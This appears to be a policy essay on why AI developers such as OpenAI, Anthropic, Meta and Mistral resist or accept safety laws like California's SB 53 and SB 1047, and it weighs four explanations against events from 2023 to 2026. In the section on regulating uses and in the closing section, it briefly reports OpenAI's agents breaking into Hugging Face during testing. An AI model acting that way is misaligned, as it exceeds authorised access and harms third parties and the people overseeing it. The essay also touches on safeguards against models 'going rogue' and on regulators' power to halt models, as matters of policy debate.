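An executive who held this view strongly would resist any Western rule that slowed American companies. Yet in the same letter Lehane announced that OpenAI would sign the EU's Code of Practice, and he offered the signature as proof that California need not regulate the company further. European duties also take up an American developer's time. His complaint was about inconsistent standards, so the reference to China made the patchwork argument more urgent but was not a separate reason.

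An executive who sincerely worried about Chinese competition would also support keeping advanced chips from China when that was inconvenient, but OpenAI went quiet on export controls while supporting them was risky. By September 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane was calling for international standards on when development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". He wanted them to be international partly because other countries' models would soon approach the frontier, which makes foreign competition a reason for rules.

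### Small firms and open models will suffer

In a 2025 letter to Newsom that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, OpenAI wrote, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Much of the cost of compliance is indeed fixed, but legislators can exempt small companies, and the objection should then fade.

For some time, OpenAI resisted bills that spared small developers their main duties, opposing SB 1047 and lobbying against SB 53. The FRONTIER Act also varies its requirements with developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

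When OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53 in August 2026, it acknowledged that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Fortune that such duties could become a "moat" if they eventually applied to younger companies, but that the protections might be necessary anyway.

Meta's complaint about open-weight models is stronger, because exemptions for small companies don't help a large company that publishes its weights. But SB 53 does not restrict the release of weights, and Meta still launched a super PAC to support state candidates who favour lighter rules. In October 2026 thezvi relayed a journalist's report that Meta had taken back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterms. Nobody has established whether Meta changed its mind or stopped funding a losing campaign.

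### Regulate uses, not models

Arthur Mensch of Mistral compared language models to a programming language and wanted the law to govern applications. The comparison works well for many ordinary harms. A bank that denies loans unfairly does wrong whichever model it uses, and regulators already know how to examine banks.

Mistral and OpenAI have both said that the risk from AI lies in how it is used. A developer who believes this should welcome rules on dangerous uses, but both companies have asked for relief from such rules. In July 2025 Mistral's founders joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay of the AI Act's main duties, including its rules for hiring, credit scoring and other high-risk uses. They may only have wanted more time to prepare. In a 2022 white paper, OpenAI asked for exemptions for some hiring and teaching tools.

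Later events have weakened the argument further. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was testing its own model, so there was no customer, application or use for a regulator to examine.

### "We already do this"

Kwon's letter also pointed to OpenAI's voluntary White House commitments and existing practices. Wiener used the same fact as an argument for the bill, which he said asked developers to do what they had already promised, as reported in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. If a company runs a safety test every time, a law requiring that test changes nothing about its testing. A company that still resists must expect some other cost, and there are four candidates:

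- the law may require things beyond the existing practice;
- the company may have to write reports and hire lawyers;
- a regulator or court may wrongly accuse it;
- it loses the freedom to change or abandon the practice later.

SB 53 is a cleaner test of executives' stated reasons than SB 1047, because under SB 53 each developer writes its own safety plan, while SB 1047 added annual audits, a shutdown duty and the risk of a court order. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and had earlier called well-designed transparency "low-cost, high-impact" in its response to Newsom's working group. OpenAI also published a safety framework but lobbied against the bill. A 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and the California Chamber of Commerce and other technology groups as opposed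 unless the bill was amended.

Defenders of this resistance have three replies, and each deserves a separate test.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom (2026), gives a version of the first reply. He said AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wants independent evaluators to compete under licences that the government can revoke if their work fails in practice. Fathom developed this model and has an interest in its adoption, but the point about frozen tests is sound, because a test that was hard in 2024 may be useless to an evaluator in 2026.

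The objection that rules become outdated is strong against a statute that lists particular tests. It doesn't apply to SB 53, because a company can rewrite its own plan. A company worried about outdated rules should also want somebody to have the power to update them. Anthropic called for this when it endorsed SB 53, but its October 2026 draft bill doesn't give anyone that power.

The second reply is that enforcement is unpredictable, and OpenAI can point to its own experience here. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Within six weeks the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it:

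1. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against a model going rogue if the model posed a high cybersecurity risk.
2. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating and released it, apparently without those safeguards.
3. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do.
4. It conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

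Nolan adds that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure this independence and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Under SB 53, a company can face a public accusation of lawbreaking, and a possible fine, over the meaning of a sentence and before anyone is hurt. OpenAI may have been right about what its sentence meant, but it had written the sentence and could have changed it before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 demands so little. Without the law, the disagreement would have ended as an argument on social media, much as earlier disputes over voluntary promises did.

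Legal exposure, the third reply, costs money even for a company that behaves well. To use invented figures, a developer that already runs every test a law requires might spend $2 million a year on reports and face a 10% chance each year of a mistaken accusation that costs $5 million to fight. The expected cost is $2.5 million a year, which is negligible for a company with $20 billion in revenue. If a regulator could also block releases, with a 2% chance each year of wrongly delaying for a month a model that earns $500 million a month, the expected cost would rise by $10 million, and the company might also lose its lead. Fear of legal error is therefore a reasonable ground for wanting a court to review a blocking order, but it explains very little of the opposition to SB 53, whose penalties are capped at $1 million per violation.

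Making a promise enforceable also harms the public in a less obvious way, because a lawyer will then advise the company to promise less or write more vaguely. Anthropic avoids this by keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy outside its legal compliance framework, which lets it state ambitions without being sued over them. But this also leaves the most ambitious promises the easiest to drop.

When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic praised SB 53 because it would ensure that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improved or competition grew. Less than two months after the law took effect, the company dropped its own pause pledge, openly citing its competitors, a pressure it had predicted.

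That leaves the freedom to change course as the most likely reason for resisting a law as light as SB 53. OpenAI and Google had already found that freedom useful in 2025, when they added clauses about careless rivals. A company can want it for good reasons, since some promises turn out to be unwise. But "we already do this" describes only what a company does now, and a law would still bind the company after it had a reason to stop. OpenAI seems to have accepted this by September 2026, when Lehane wrote that AI-accelerated development demanded "more than voluntary commitments".

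### Four explanations of the pattern

Critics, former employees and the companies themselves have offered several explanations for why people who warn of catastrophe have so often resisted rules meant to prevent it. The table compares four of them with events from 2023 to 2026. "Partly" means the explanation needs an extra assumption.

| What happened | The warnings are marketing | Sincere, but trapped in a race | Sincere, but trust themselves over regulators | Views changed with the evidence |
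|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman wanted a licensing agency in 2023; OpenAI asked for a voluntary scheme in 2025 | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which also bound its rivals | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| OpenAI backed a liability shield in April 2026 | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic opposed the shield, and defended blocking authority after officials had cut off its models | No | Yes | No | Partly |
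| Anthropic's October draft let no regulator set standards | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI sought mandatory rules after the Hugging Face attack | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026 with no incident to force it | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

According to the marketing theory, talk of danger advertises a powerful product and attracts investors, which is close to David Sacks's charge of fear-mongering. The theory easily explains most of the table, because a person who doesn't believe the warnings has no reason to accept burdens. It doesn't easily explain Anthropic's behaviour in June 2026, when the company kept defending the government's power to withdraw its models during the weeks when customers could not use them. A company interested only in sales would be unlikely to do that. The theory also doesn't explain why some researchers resigned or why some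 employees publicly contradicted their employers over SB 1047, since they were not selling anything.

Transformer's description of executives caught in a prisoner's dilemma and Just Security's view that the causes are structural both fit the second explanation, that companies are in a race. A race explains why a frightened executive won't stop alone, and why Anthropic's pledge became harder to keep as its revenue grew. It does not explain resistance to a rule such as SB 1047, which would have bound the main American rivals alike. The usual answer is that the bill would not have bound China, but OpenAI's chief complaint in 2024 was that California was the wrong government to impose such a rule. A race also doesn't explain support for a liability shield, which would not help any company escape it.

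A third explanation, which assumes neither bad faith nor helplessness, is that an executive may think the danger is real and that his own engineers understand it better than any official. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024 about the agency planned under SB 1047. This explanation also fits both companies' habit of pausing when they choose and deciding for themselves when to resume. Cimino expressed a similar view in defending the October draft, writing that the power to halt a model was substantial and "should be guarded against abuse". His concern was reasonable after the June order against Anthropic.

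thezvi was not persuaded, and thought the company was putting its business interests first. He argued that errors with frontier AI may be irreversible, so a regulator should be able to halt a model immediately and argue about it afterwards. Distrust of officials also cannot account for a shield against lawsuits by victims, unless it extends to juries. Nor does it explain why Altman once asked for an agency that could put his own company out of business.

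Lehane gives the fourth explanation for OpenAI's change of course, and the timing supports him, since the change came soon after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic also changed its draft after the summer's incidents, to let a court halt a model's internal use as well as its release. thezvi, who disliked the draft, called this a big improvement.

But OpenAI moved in the opposite direction between 2023 and 2025, when its models were also improving. If the company had based its position on evidence all along, it should have asked for more regulation in 2025 than in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, the former employees who criticised OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, had noticed the first part of this shift.

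Politics changed at about the same time as the evidence. Eight states suing OpenAI asked for a ban on further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards existed, according to thezvi. Lau and colleagues reported an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. A company that was only following public opinion would also have become more accepting of rules that autumn. OpenAI changed its position before the election, while the president was still dismissing guardrails, which is some evidence for Lehane's account. The evidence against it is that Zuckerberg had seen the same incidents and still saw no need for the industry to coordinate, and that OpenAI has not withdrawn its June objection to letting a federal agency block a release.
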